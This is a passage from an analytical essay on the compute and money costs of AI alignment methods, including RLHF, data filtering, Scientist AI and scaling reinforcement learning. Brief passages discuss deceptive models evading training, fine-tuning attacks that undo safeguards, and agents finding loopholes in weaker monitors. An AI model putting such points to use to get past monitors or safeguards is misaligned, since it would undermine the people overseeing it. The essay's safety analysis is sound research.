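Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably went on ordinary pretraining text rather than on reinforcement learning itself. In OpenAI's first experiments, RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests, including two of reading comprehension. To limit the damage, the researchers mixed pretraining text into this stage, with eight pieces of text for every answer the model generated. It generated 256,000 answers, so it also trained on about two million pieces of text. If each filled the model's window of about 2,000 tokens, that is some 4 billion tokens, which by the same rule of thumb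 took about 50 petaflop/s-days. That leaves about 10 for everything else in the stage, or 0.3% of pretraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives a similar outside estimate of about 0.1% for supervised fine-tuning and 0.2% for the training that uses human comparisons. So OpenAI seems to have used several times more compute to preserve the model's existing abilities than to train it on human preferences, and it still didn't recover all of the lost performance.

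The researchers also saved compute by using only 6 billion parameters for the reward model and for a second network that estimates how much reward to expect. They wrote that 175-billion-parameter versions would have needed much more compute, and in early trials the small reward models led to equally good results. Not every proposal can save compute this way. In amplification, for instance, the overseer is a person helped by the model itself, so the helper is as large as the model in training.

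Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the cost of making a model more aligned is modest compared with pretraining. Since people preferred even a much smaller InstructGPT to GPT-3, a company with no interest in safety would also have had good commercial reasons to pay for RLHF. With such a method, a rival that ignores safety also pays part of the alignment cost *a*, so the disadvantage in a race is smaller than the difference in compute alone would imply.

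### Why Leike's estimate is higher

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike made a "pretty rough" guess that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The two training runs in the table add up to only 1.8% of GPT-3's pretraining compute.

The 1.8% covers a single run of each stage, while Leike also counted the software for RLHF, the researchers' work, and the hiring and management of the people who wrote and compared answers, about 40 contractors at OpenAI. The researchers also had to experiment to choose settings. For supervised fine-tuning of the largest model, they tried five learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the parameters. If each trial was a full run, the trials took about 25 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for a single run. The denominators also differ, because GPT-3's development cost includes research as well as the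 final run.

Leike's figure better reflects what a company has to budget for, although it is only a guess and he gave no breakdown. The compute figures are more precise but leave out people's time, which was one of the main worries about debate and amplification in 2020.

Leike thought that most of the development cost didn't depend on the size of the model, so aligning a model ten times larger would have taken about the same effort. If the base cost rises tenfold and the alignment cost stays the same, the percentage falls from 5–20% to 0.5–2%, consistent with the shared-base argument. But he added that in practice a more expensive model justifies a larger alignment team, in which case the percentage falls more slowly or not at all.

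He used similar arithmetic for AI systems that do alignment research. If an unaligned AI could do the research needed for a new AI system with compute worth 1% of that system's development cost, an AI with a 1,000% performance tax would need eleven times as much compute, worth 11% of the development cost. The research would then make up just under 10% of the combined cost of the research and the new system (11/111).

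This tax applies to running a finished AI system, so the example doesn't estimate the cost of RLHF or any other training method. It does show why the starting share matters, since the same 1,000% tax on something that began at 30% of the development cost would raise it to 330% of that cost. Leike also warned that the calculation holds only if the next generation's performance tax isn't much higher than the current one's. Otherwise the taxes compound across generations.

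### Which costs to count

The formula is sound, but the 4% in the example applies to only one decision. Other decisions require different calculations, shown here with the same figures of 100, 2 and 6.

| Decision | What to compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can a developer who pays for everything use the dearer method and keep up? | P + a | 102 against 106, about 4% more |
| Which method should a team use on a base model it already has? | a | 2 against 6, three times as much |
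| Which method should a team use for ten models made from one base? | P/10 + a for each model | 12 against 16, a third more |
| How much more money does the dearer method need? | a₂ − a₁ | 4, whatever P is |

The total cost is closest to what Hubinger meant by training competitiveness, because his test covers the whole procedure and rivals have to pay for pretraining too. A careless rival with a budget of 106 could choose the cheaper method and spend the remaining 4 on a bigger pretraining run. That 4% increase in pretraining is unlikely to decide a race by itself.

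The extra 4 stays the same however much pretraining costs. If each unit is a million dollars, the more expensive method needs another $4 million whether pretraining cost $100 million or $1 billion. A company that has just spent $1 billion can probably afford that. A university group working on a base model that someone else trained and released may not be able to, and it never had to pay the pretraining cost P.

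Even a company that did pay for the base model can't get the money back by choosing a different method. P is then a sunk cost, and a sensible team ignores it. If the team has 6 left, it can use the expensive method once, or use the cheap one and have 4 left for testing, so the threefold difference matters again. But a ratio alone doesn't make a cost important. Hardly any developer would choose on price between methods that cost 0.02 and 0.06, though these also differ threefold. The sunk-cost objection is strongest when the post-training budget is tight. It no longer applies when the developer starts to plan the next base model, because that money is still unspent.

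The relative gap between two methods also grows when several models share the base cost. A developer may use one base for a chat assistant, a coding model and a series of updates. With n models, each one's share of the total is P/n + a, so as n grows, the ratio of the two methods' costs moves away from 1 and towards a₂/a₁. For InstructGPT, adding reinforcement learning to a single fine-tuned model raised the total by 1.6%. If OpenAI had made ten such models from GPT-3 and repeated the post-training for each, reinforcement learning would have raised the total by about 16%.

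The calculation by number of models assumes that each model needs its own alignment run, as when a company plans a family of products and has to align each one separately. A developer who aligns one model and then makes small changes for each use pays the method cost only once, so the two methods again differ in cost by about 4%. This approach is safe only if the model stays aligned through the later changes.

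A shared base also makes failed safety checks cheaper. If each failure means starting again from pretraining, and a model passes with probability p, the expected cost is (P + a)/p. If the team can return to the same base and repeat only the alignment stage, the expected cost is P + a/p. With a pass rate of one in ten and the cheaper method, that is 120 instead of 1,020. Relaxed adversarial training, which trains a model to pass its overseer's checks, then saves less. But if the fault lies in the base itself, as Kokotajlo feared, repeating the alignment stage won't remove it, and the team has to pay for pretraining again.

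Sharing a pretrained model reduces the relative differences between alignment methods much less in calendar time than in compute. Leike wrote that all the alignment steps took about nine months for GPT-3, and that OpenAI could later do them in three because it reused data and code. If pretraining takes four months, the model is ready after seven months with a method that takes three, and after thirteen with a method that takes nine. A new alignment method, with no data or code to reuse, may at first take closer to nine months than three, even if it uses a small percentage of the total compute.

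## Proposals that need a different base model

Sharing a base model narrows the relative cost gap only between methods that can use the same one. Most of the 2020 proposals can, because amplification, reward modelling and debate all give feedback to a model, which can be an ordinary base model that already reads and writes well. The other three proposals are harder to build on such a model.

| Proposal | Can it start from an ordinary base model? | Main cost besides the shared base |
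|---|---|---|
| Amplification (five versions), reward modelling (two), debate | Yes | Fine-tuning with the method's own kind of feedback |
| Microscope AI | Yes, if the model passes inspection | Extracting what the model has learned |
| Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | Not as described in 2020 | A long training run in simulated environments |
| STEM AI | No | Its own pretraining |

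Starting from a finished base model may still weaken proposals that use relaxed adversarial training. Hubinger thought this method might prevent deception from ever arising, because it pushes the model away from deception throughout training. A developer who adds it to an existing base model starts pushing only after pretraining, which is fine if pretraining never produces a deceptive model. If it can, the overseer has to work during pretraining too, and the cost of oversight grows with the cost of the base model.

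STEM AI must not know much about people, and an ordinary base model knows a lot about them. A developer could try to suppress this knowledge after pretraining. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few hundred steps of further training are enough to undo existing safeguards of this kind, which usually cover a few dangerous topics rather than everything about human beings. So STEM AI needs its own pretraining run. The developer would probably need another run as well, because Hubinger says STEM AI is the only proposal on his list that can't help with alignment research, since it must not think about people. A company that wants such help has to pay for a second system.

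The 2020 version of reinforcement learning with transparency tools has no pretraining to share, because the agents learn everything in the simulated environment. A developer today could put an ordinary base model into that environment instead, which would make the environment a method cost. But this would change the argument for safety, which rested on the hope that agents would become cooperative because cooperation benefited them as they developed. A base model already has habits learned from human text, so the developer would have to find out whether the environment had changed those habits or only hidden them.

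### What microscope AI has to pay for

Microscope AI needs no alignment training, so its total cost is that of training the base model and extracting knowledge from it. But in Hubinger's version, developers use transparency tools to check whether the base model is performing optimization, meaning that it searches for ways to achieve some goal, and stop if they find that it is. If an existing base model fails this check, they need a different one.

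Hubinger expected the cost of extraction to depend heavily on the available transparency tools. A developer pays for fine-tuning once per model, but people pay for extraction each time they want to learn something new. Suppose a finding takes a team of specialists a month and costs $100,000. Ten findings add 1% to the cost of a $100 million base model, and a thousand double it. Each finding could also cost more in a larger model, because there is more to search through. A shared base therefore makes microscope AI look cheap mainly when people want a few important answers, which is also the use Hubinger thought most promising.

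### Methods that change the pretraining text

Some newer methods act during pretraining itself, usually by marking, removing or adding text. The result is a different base model.

In an early example, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of using human preferences in pretraining, across three tasks. The best overall was conditional training, in which a reward model scores the pretraining text and the network learns to predict the text given its score. The network still learns from bad text, but it learns that the text is bad, so a developer can later ask for good text. Conditional training cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten and kept the performance of ordinary pretraining. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which covers the same experiments, adds that conditional training was worse than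 unlikelihood training at resisting deliberate attempts to provoke toxic text, and worse than filtering out bad text on a programming test.

The extra compute goes to scoring the text. By the usual rules of thumb, scoring all of it with a reward model of R parameters increases the compute for pretraining a model with N parameters by a fraction 2R/(6N), or R/(3N). The increase is 1.1% with the sizes used for InstructGPT, a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter main model, and a third if the reward model is as large as the main model. *Aligning language models with human preferences* also describes the compute needed for scoring as low, and cites later work that got good results on toxicity by marking only a fraction of the text.

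O'Brien and colleagues removed text instead. They wanted models that know little about the biology relevant to weapons, and they trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program looks for words from a list of technical terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain too few of these to need a closer look, and they go straight into the training set.
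2. A small language model reads the remaining documents and removes those that seem to be about the dangerous topics.

In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word list flagged. The average score on two tests of hazardous biology fell from 39.7% to 29.9%, while the average on four general tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%. The filtered models also resisted relearning this knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. However, they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and no defence the researchers tried withstood an attack that combined such prompts with further training.

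The full two-stage filter used 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which added 0.83% to the 3.14 × 10²² FLOP used to train one model. About 70% of the filter's compute went to preparation, such as generating and labelling examples to train the small model. The preparation doesn't have to grow with the main model, and the compute needed to read the documents depends on the amount of text, not on the main model's size. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the same procedure would add only about 0.03%, if a similar share of documents needed the second stage.

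Removing text works less well when the aim is to change how a model behaves. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that training only on the safe part of the data made attacks on the model more successful. Success rates fell when the researchers rewrote the unsafe text carefully and sensitively and put it back. Further additions brought the rate down to 20.0%, the lowest in the study, measured after harmless further training on school mathematics, which can weaken a model's safeguards. Removal alone probably made the model easier to attack because a model that has never seen a dangerous request has never seen a good response to one. These results are compatible with those on biology, where the aim was to keep the model ignorant of a narrow subject.

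*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives another reason why safe text may not be enough. It uses an artificial medical world where what counts as safe is defined exactly. Models trained only on safe text from this world could still combine what they had learned into unsafe behaviour. As a remedy, the paper proposes inserting short reflections about safety into the pretraining text at regular intervals.

What pretraining text says about AI can influence how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with different amounts of text about AI in their training data. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. An ordinary base model therefore already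 has tendencies it picked up from such text, and part of what a later alignment method does may be to correct them.

Adding text costs more than filtering it, because a model has to write the text and the network has to train on it. If the new documents increase the amount of text by 1%, training on them adds about 1% to the cost of pretraining. Writing them with a model of the same size adds another 0.3% in FLOP, though the real cost is higher because models generate text inefficiently. If the new documents replace other text, the only added cost is writing them, but the network loses whatever it would have learned from the text they replaced.

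### Filtering once or pretraining twice

All these overheads are calculated for a developer who was going to pretrain a model anyway. For example, the base cost might be 100 and the cost of a filter 0.8.

| Developer's situation | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| About to train a new base model, and filters the text first | 0.8 |
| Already has an unfiltered base and wants to replace it now | 100.8 |
| Wants to offer both a filtered and an unfiltered model | 100.8 |

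In the second case, the developer can often wait for its next base model. Leading companies train new ones regularly, so a company that applies the filter to its next one pays 0.8 and goes without the safeguard until then. A developer that can't afford to pretrain has to use an existing base model as it is.

Repeating only the end of pretraining is a cheaper compromise. In the *Deep Ignorance* models, the last stage, which used more specialised text, was 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens, or 9%. Redoing just that stage might be enough to add documents about well-behaved AI, but it can't prevent the network from learning dangerous biology from the first 500 billion tokens.

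The research needed to choose a filter costs far more than the filter. O'Brien and colleagues released four versions of the first training stage and six combinations of the first stage with the last. If the combinations share their first stages, all this training took about 2.3 trillion tokens, more than four times what a single model needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that experiments with pretraining data can be expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. Developers can save money by experimenting on small models, but the results may not hold for a large one, and developers may find that out only after paying for the full run.

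Once a treated base model exists, other methods can build on it. For example, debate and RLHF can both start from a filtered model, and the cost of filtering then becomes part of P.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a larger change to pretraining. It described Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. People could use it to help build more capable AI safely, among other things. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, is developing the idea at the non-profit LawZero.

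Scientist AI estimates the probability that a statement is true, whereas an ordinary base model predicts what a person would write next. Its training data would come from much the same text, but with most sentences rewritten to report that somebody made a claim. If an author writes that a medicine works, the system learns that the author said so, and has to estimate whether the medicine works as part of explaining why the author said it. Only material such as proofs, program outputs and direct measurements enters the data as fact. Training must also never reward the system for what happens after it gives an answer, which rules out reinforcement learning towards future outcomes.

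Whether a developer can build such a system from an existing model depends on how strong an assurance is needed. In an April 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that his mathematical guarantees require training from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing model would be much cheaper and might still work well, but it would lose the guarantees.

The reason lies in the form of the guarantee. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove that

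probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, at any level of training error, among the networks that training might start from. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In one example, Scientist AI checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users means wrongly approving 100 replies to each. If each of these 10,000 errors had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Nothing would coordinate the errors of a network with random parameters. But a pretrained model has learned from human text how people deceive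 one another, and a single habit could cause all 10,000 errors. The argument that R is tiny therefore fails for networks that start from such a model, although the inequality still holds.

The guarantee is still conditional when the model is trained from scratch. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice. A network that starts out random will also read about deception, and the proposal relies on the special format of the data and the training rules to keep C small. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor.

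Bengio doesn't expect training from scratch to cost much more than ordinary pretraining, because it can use the same kinds of network, the same algorithms and the same raw text. This is a forecast, since nobody has yet built the system at full scale, and two parts of the design could raise the cost. The first is recasting the text, for which the 2026 paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm. If a model a tenth the size of the main one has to read and rewrite all the text, that adds about 7% in FLOP, and more in cost because generating text is inefficient. The second is that the system has to consider possible explanations for each claim, including whether the claim is true. If this doubles the text the network processes, it roughly doubles the training compute.

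LawZero can't yet afford a full-scale version. Bengio said in the interview that it had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and expected to have hundreds of millions soon, but that a full-scale model would cost billions. He plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. He also wants to fine-tune larger existing models to see whether they become more honest without losing ability. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate aim is a guardrail for existing models, and that a new model may come later.

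Training a guardrail can also be expensive. Bengio agreed in the interview that training a Scientist AI as capable as the system it monitors would roughly double the compute. He said a guardrail can use less because it specialises in predicting harm, but warned that an agent might find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself. The saving therefore depends on how far specialisation makes up for lower general ability. A company that uses a second copy of its own model as the monitor has to run it but doesn't have to train another model. Bengio objects that such a monitor may be as dishonest as the model it watches.

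Wiblin, the interviewer, says critics think frontier AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI may come too late. Fine-tuning is the best answer to this objection, but it loses the guarantee that distinguishes the proposal from others.

### Cost gaps that a shared base doesn't reduce

If the bases cost P₁ and P₂ and the methods add a₁ and a₂, the ratio of the totals is (P₂ + a₂)/(P₁ + a₁). If both bases grow in proportion while the method costs stay fixed, this ratio approaches P₂/P₁ instead of 1. Suppose an ordinary base costs 100, a Scientist AI base costs 120, and each needs 2 more for alignment. The totals are 102 and 122, or 1,002 and 1,202 if pretraining becomes ten times as expensive. The gap is about 20% in both cases. For a developer who needs both systems, adding the second base more than doubles the total cost at either scale.

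The shared-base argument therefore never applied to STEM AI, to agents trained entirely in simulated environments, or to a Scientist AI trained from scratch. It covers filtering data before the first pretraining run, but not pretraining again to remove something from a model. It also doesn't limit the cost of extraction in microscope AI. The argument does hold for amplification, reward modelling and debate, where a shared base makes the relative differences in training cost smaller as long as fine-tuning remains a small part of the total.

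## How much of training now goes to reinforcement learning

In 2022, fine-tuning took a small share of training compute. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. Reasoning models have raised that share, though it is hard to say by how much. A few developers have published how much compute they used, and outside analysts have estimated it for some other models. The highest figures are developers' own claims, which outsiders can't check.

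Many sources compare the cost of RL with the cost of pretraining. The RL share, r, is RL's part of the total cost of a training run. If RL costs x times as much as pretraining and the other stages are cheap,

r = x / (1 + x)

If RL costs 5% as much as pretraining, it makes up 4.8% of their combined cost, so the two figures are almost the same. But if RL costs as much as pretraining, it makes up 50% of the total, and it has to cost nine times as much to make up 90%.

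### What DeepSeek spent

The best figures come from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models and, unusually, some of their costs. It released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3's base model, in January 2025.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) measures training compute in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip, here Nvidia's H800. Pretraining took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and all of post-training took 5,000. At the report's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $5,576,000, of which post-training was less than 0.2%. But V3 learned to reason partly by distillation from R1 models, and the 5,000 GPU-hours can't include training those models.

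DeepSeek disclosed the cost of training R1 in 2025, in a supplement to its *Nature* paper on the model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that it was $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, V3. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 H800s. That is about 41,000 GPU-hours, or $82,000 at $2 an hour, so the $294,000 must also cover other work. The $294,000 is 5.3% of what V3 cost, which puts RL's share of R1's total training cost at 5% or a little less.

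Outside analysts had expected more. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. That is a fifth of the cost of pretraining, which Epoch AI calculated as $5.3 million from DeepSeek's own report.

The disclosed cost is less than a third of the estimate, and the estimated FLOP figure was probably even further off. If DeepSeek again assumed $2 per GPU-hour, $294,000 pays for 147,000 GPU-hours. An H800 can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so even at 100% utilization those hours would yield only 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP. 8-bit arithmetic is faster, but reaching the estimate would still take about 75% utilization, which is much more than RL achieves. At a more realistic 5–20% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, R1 used 0.3–1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1–3% of the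 roughly 3 × 10²⁴ used for V3.

### The forecast that reinforcement learning would catch up

In May 2025, before DeepSeek disclosed R1's cost, Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* how soon RL would use as much compute as the largest training runs. He based his estimate on R1 and two other models. Nvidia had reported 140,000 H100 GPU-hours for the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, or about 10²³ FLOP, which is less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain the Llama model it came from.

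Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used far less compute. It trained for 90 steps, each with eight attempts at 64 problems. If each attempt was about 10,000 tokens long, the model generated about 460 million tokens. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training its 14 billion parameters on them took 6 × 14 billion × 460 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute. But both companies had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by other models, R1 in Nvidia's case and OpenAI's o3-mini in Microsoft's, so other developers had already done much of the reinforcement learning behind these two models.

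The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that a typical reasoning stage in 2025 took 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with more than 10²⁶ for the whole training of xAI's Grok 3. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL but working to raise that to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. In June, Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, written for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, found that spending on RL was still generally small compared with pretraining.

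The forecast depends mostly on how fast RL compute grows. OpenAI said it had trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, its predecessor of four months earlier. Josh You took this to mean RL compute only, because OpenAI's chart showed an early version with a ten-thousandth of the compute already solving about a quarter of a hard mathematics test. A model with so little total training could hardly have done that. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would go from 10²³–10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP in 6 to 15 months. He concluded that it would probably reach the frontier of total training compute by 2026. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

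The high estimate for R1 has little effect on this forecast, because at such a growth rate a starting point ten times too high would delay the crossing by only three to five months. A more serious uncertainty, which Josh You also mentions, is whether companies could find enough hard, varied problems with checkable answers to sustain that growth.

### Claims of parity

The earliest claim that RL compute had caught up with pretraining compute came in July 2025, in a chart from xAI's launch video for Grok 4. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, reproduces the chart in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* and reads it as suggesting that the two had become about equal. A chart in a launch video is weak evidence, and the comparison depends heavily on whether the bars stand for FLOP or chip time. But if the chart is right, and if Grok 4's pretraining was about as large as Grok 3's total, xAI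 used something like 10²⁶ FLOP on RL only two months after Epoch's forecast.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has made a stronger claim about a more specialised model. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the company says that it scaled RL up twentyfold on the same base model it had used for Composer 1, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base. If nearly all of this post-training was RL, then Composer 1's RL used at least a twentieth as much compute as pretraining. RL's share of training compute would then have risen from perhaps 5% to above 50% in a few months.

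Cursor's next models started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of the latest model's compute to "additional training and RL". That is an upper limit on RL's share, because Cursor's forum post about the launch describes Composer 2.5 as including continued pretraining, which is more next-token prediction on chosen text. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same two phases for the previous model, continued pretraining on a large body of mostly code followed by RL, but doesn't divide the compute between them.

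The table shows how uneven the evidence is.

| Model | Cost compared with pretraining | Share of total | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 0.2% (all post-training) | 0.2% | Disclosed, GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 5.3% | About 5% | Disclosed, dollars |
| Phi-4-reasoning, by May 2025 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Estimated, FLOP |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, by May 2025 | Under 1% | Under 1% | Estimated from disclosed GPU-hours |
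| Grok 4, July 2025 | About 100% | About 50% | Claimed, chart |
| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | Over 100% (all post-training) | Over 50% | Claimed |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | Up to 570% (includes continued pretraining) | Up to 85% | Claimed |

Epoch's forecast therefore seems to have come true for xAI, and earlier than expected. Because a base model's pretraining can be much smaller than the largest training runs, Cursor's figures support only the weaker conclusion that RL can take more compute than the pretraining of the same model. Cursor also didn't have to pay for Kimi K2.5's pretraining, so all of its own spending on Composer 2.5 went to later stages. Its next model may be different, since *Composer 2.5* announces a much larger one that Cursor is training from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

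The share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning is unknown for the leading closed models. OpenAI removed the absolute numbers from the compute axes of its published o1 charts, and it hasn't said how many FLOP the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 represents. Ord guessed in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic probably used almost as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The published evidence doesn't rule out a share of 20% or 70% for their current models.

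### Why reinforcement learning takes more of the money than of the arithmetic

For R1, RL took about 5% of the dollars but probably only 1–3% of the FLOP. The gap comes from RL's low utilization. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI article on two Chinese developers' budgets, use this conversion:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

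On chips that cost $2 an hour and have a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2.2 million at 25% utilization and $5.6 million at 10%.

Most of the loss in utilization comes from generating the rollouts. Suppose chips reach 30% utilization while training on the rollouts but only 3% while generating them. Generating a token takes a third as many FLOP as training on it, so generation is only a quarter of the FLOP. But it takes 77% of the time, which lowers utilization over the whole stage to about 9%.

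Patel and AJ describe other delays. A model learning to use software has to wait for the software to respond, and most such environments run on separate machines with ordinary processors. After each update, the chips that train the model have to send the new parameters to the chips that generate rollouts, which can leave many chips underused. Longer tasks slow each round of training. Some methods generate hundreds of rollouts for a single question, so these delays add up.

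Developers can recover part of the loss. Cursor runs training and generation on separate groups of chips that don't wait for each other, and the generating chips can load new parameters in the middle of a rollout. This keeps the chips busier, but the model then learns partly from attempts that a slightly older version of itself began, which can make training unstable. Chip time may also be cheaper for generation than for pretraining. Patel and AJ know of at least one company that generates training data on chips it keeps for its customers when the customers don't need them.

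Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilization for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. For RL, they assume 5–20% in the body of their article but 1–10% in the appendix, and they don't explain the discrepancy. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 23% for pretraining and either 10% or 3% for RL, so a FLOP of RL costs either 2.3 or about 7 times as much as a FLOP of pretraining.

| RL's share of FLOP | RL's share of dollars, at 10% utilization | RL's share of dollars, at 3% utilization |
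|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 7% |
| 10% | 20% | 45% |
| 50% | 70% | 88% |

If xAI's chart shows FLOP, RL may have taken well over half of the money spent on Grok 4's training run. If it shows chip time, RL took about half of the money and much less than half of the FLOP. Competition between developers depends on money and chip time, so RL's share of spending is a better measure for training competitiveness than its share of FLOP.

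### How much a model learns from a rollout

Whether reinforcement learning's share of training keeps rising depends on what developers get for the money. Ord thinks they get little. One reason he gives, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), concerns information, which is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

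In pretraining, specifying the correct next token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Much of any text is predictable, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. He checks this against GPT-4, assuming it has about 10¹² parameters of roughly 30 bits each and about 10¹³ tokens of training text, which gives the model room to store 3 bits per token.

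In RL with a pass-or-fail score, the model gets at most one bit of information per rollout, and only if it succeeds half the time. If it succeeds nine times in ten, the result is less surprising and carries about 0.47 bits. A rollout of 10,000 tokens, about the length for early reasoning models, provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than pretraining. Agents working on long software tasks may write a million tokens before they get a score, which makes the difference a hundred times larger.

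Ord doesn't claim that RL is useless. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn less than the limit from text. Partial credit can provide more than one bit, and learning that a program failed its tests is probably more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website. RL has also worked, since o3 was much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models, although very little of the information in it can have come from RL. Ord's best guess is that, because RL provides information so slowly, models improve at what developers train them on and less at everything else.

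### Evidence on scaling

His other argument, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, uses OpenAI's published charts. For o1, a hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer questions raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale the line for RL is half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many powers of ten, which here means 10,000 times as much RL compute instead of 100. A later chart is roughly consistent with this, showing scores rising from 26% to 88% across o1 and o3 as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

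Ord combines this with earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in the compute used to answer. RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining, which was roughly the step between GPT generations.

Tenfold increases in RL compute were affordable while RL was a tiny share of training. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of the cost of pretraining increases the total by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, and each tenfold increase after that raises the total almost tenfold. Ord estimated that RL had grown about a millionfold by late 2025 while no more than doubling the total training cost. Another millionfold increase would need five new data centres the size of xAI's for each chip that xAI had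 used for Grok 4. It would also need five years of the world's electricity. He expected one or two more jumps from RL before it became too expensive.

In the online discussion of the paper, Ord accepted a reader's point that the argument from information doesn't explain the shallow slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same gain, its line on the chart would be further to the right but just as steep. The line would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

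The cause could be that rollouts get longer during training. During R1's training, the average answer grew steadily from around 500 tokens to around 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, the total number of tokens grows with the square of that number. A hundred times as much compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope. If so, developers could recover some of the lost slope by keeping rollouts short. Cursor already penalizes length, most heavily on easy tasks, to make its models faster.

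The same reader suspected that companies had increased compute faster than they had collected good problems, because compute was cheap at this scale. If so, models would have overfitted to a limited set of problems. As RL becomes expensive, it makes sense to spend more on problems too, and the slope should improve. He guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL, rather than a million times as much.

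Independent studies are few and mostly small. In 2025, Josh You knew of no rigorous scaling laws for RL. *DeepSearch* (2025), which tested mathematical models with 1.5 billion parameters, found that the gains from training for longer became marginal as compute grew exponentially. It presents this as a basic limit and proposes a more systematic search for solutions instead. But any logarithmic curve, including the one for pretraining, shows diminishing returns like these, so the result is little help in judging whether RL or pretraining is the better use of compute. Cursor reports steady gains over its twentyfold increase, measured on an internal test.

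### How high the share could go

Bad returns don't have to mean a small share. Suppose performance is roughly

p × log(pretraining cost) + q × log(RL cost)

where p and q are the slopes of the two lines. The best way to divide a fixed budget is then in proportion to the slopes, so r = q / (p + q). If RL needs a millionfold increase to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining, as Ord estimates, its slope is a third as large and the best share is 25%. With the more optimistic guess it is 33–40%.

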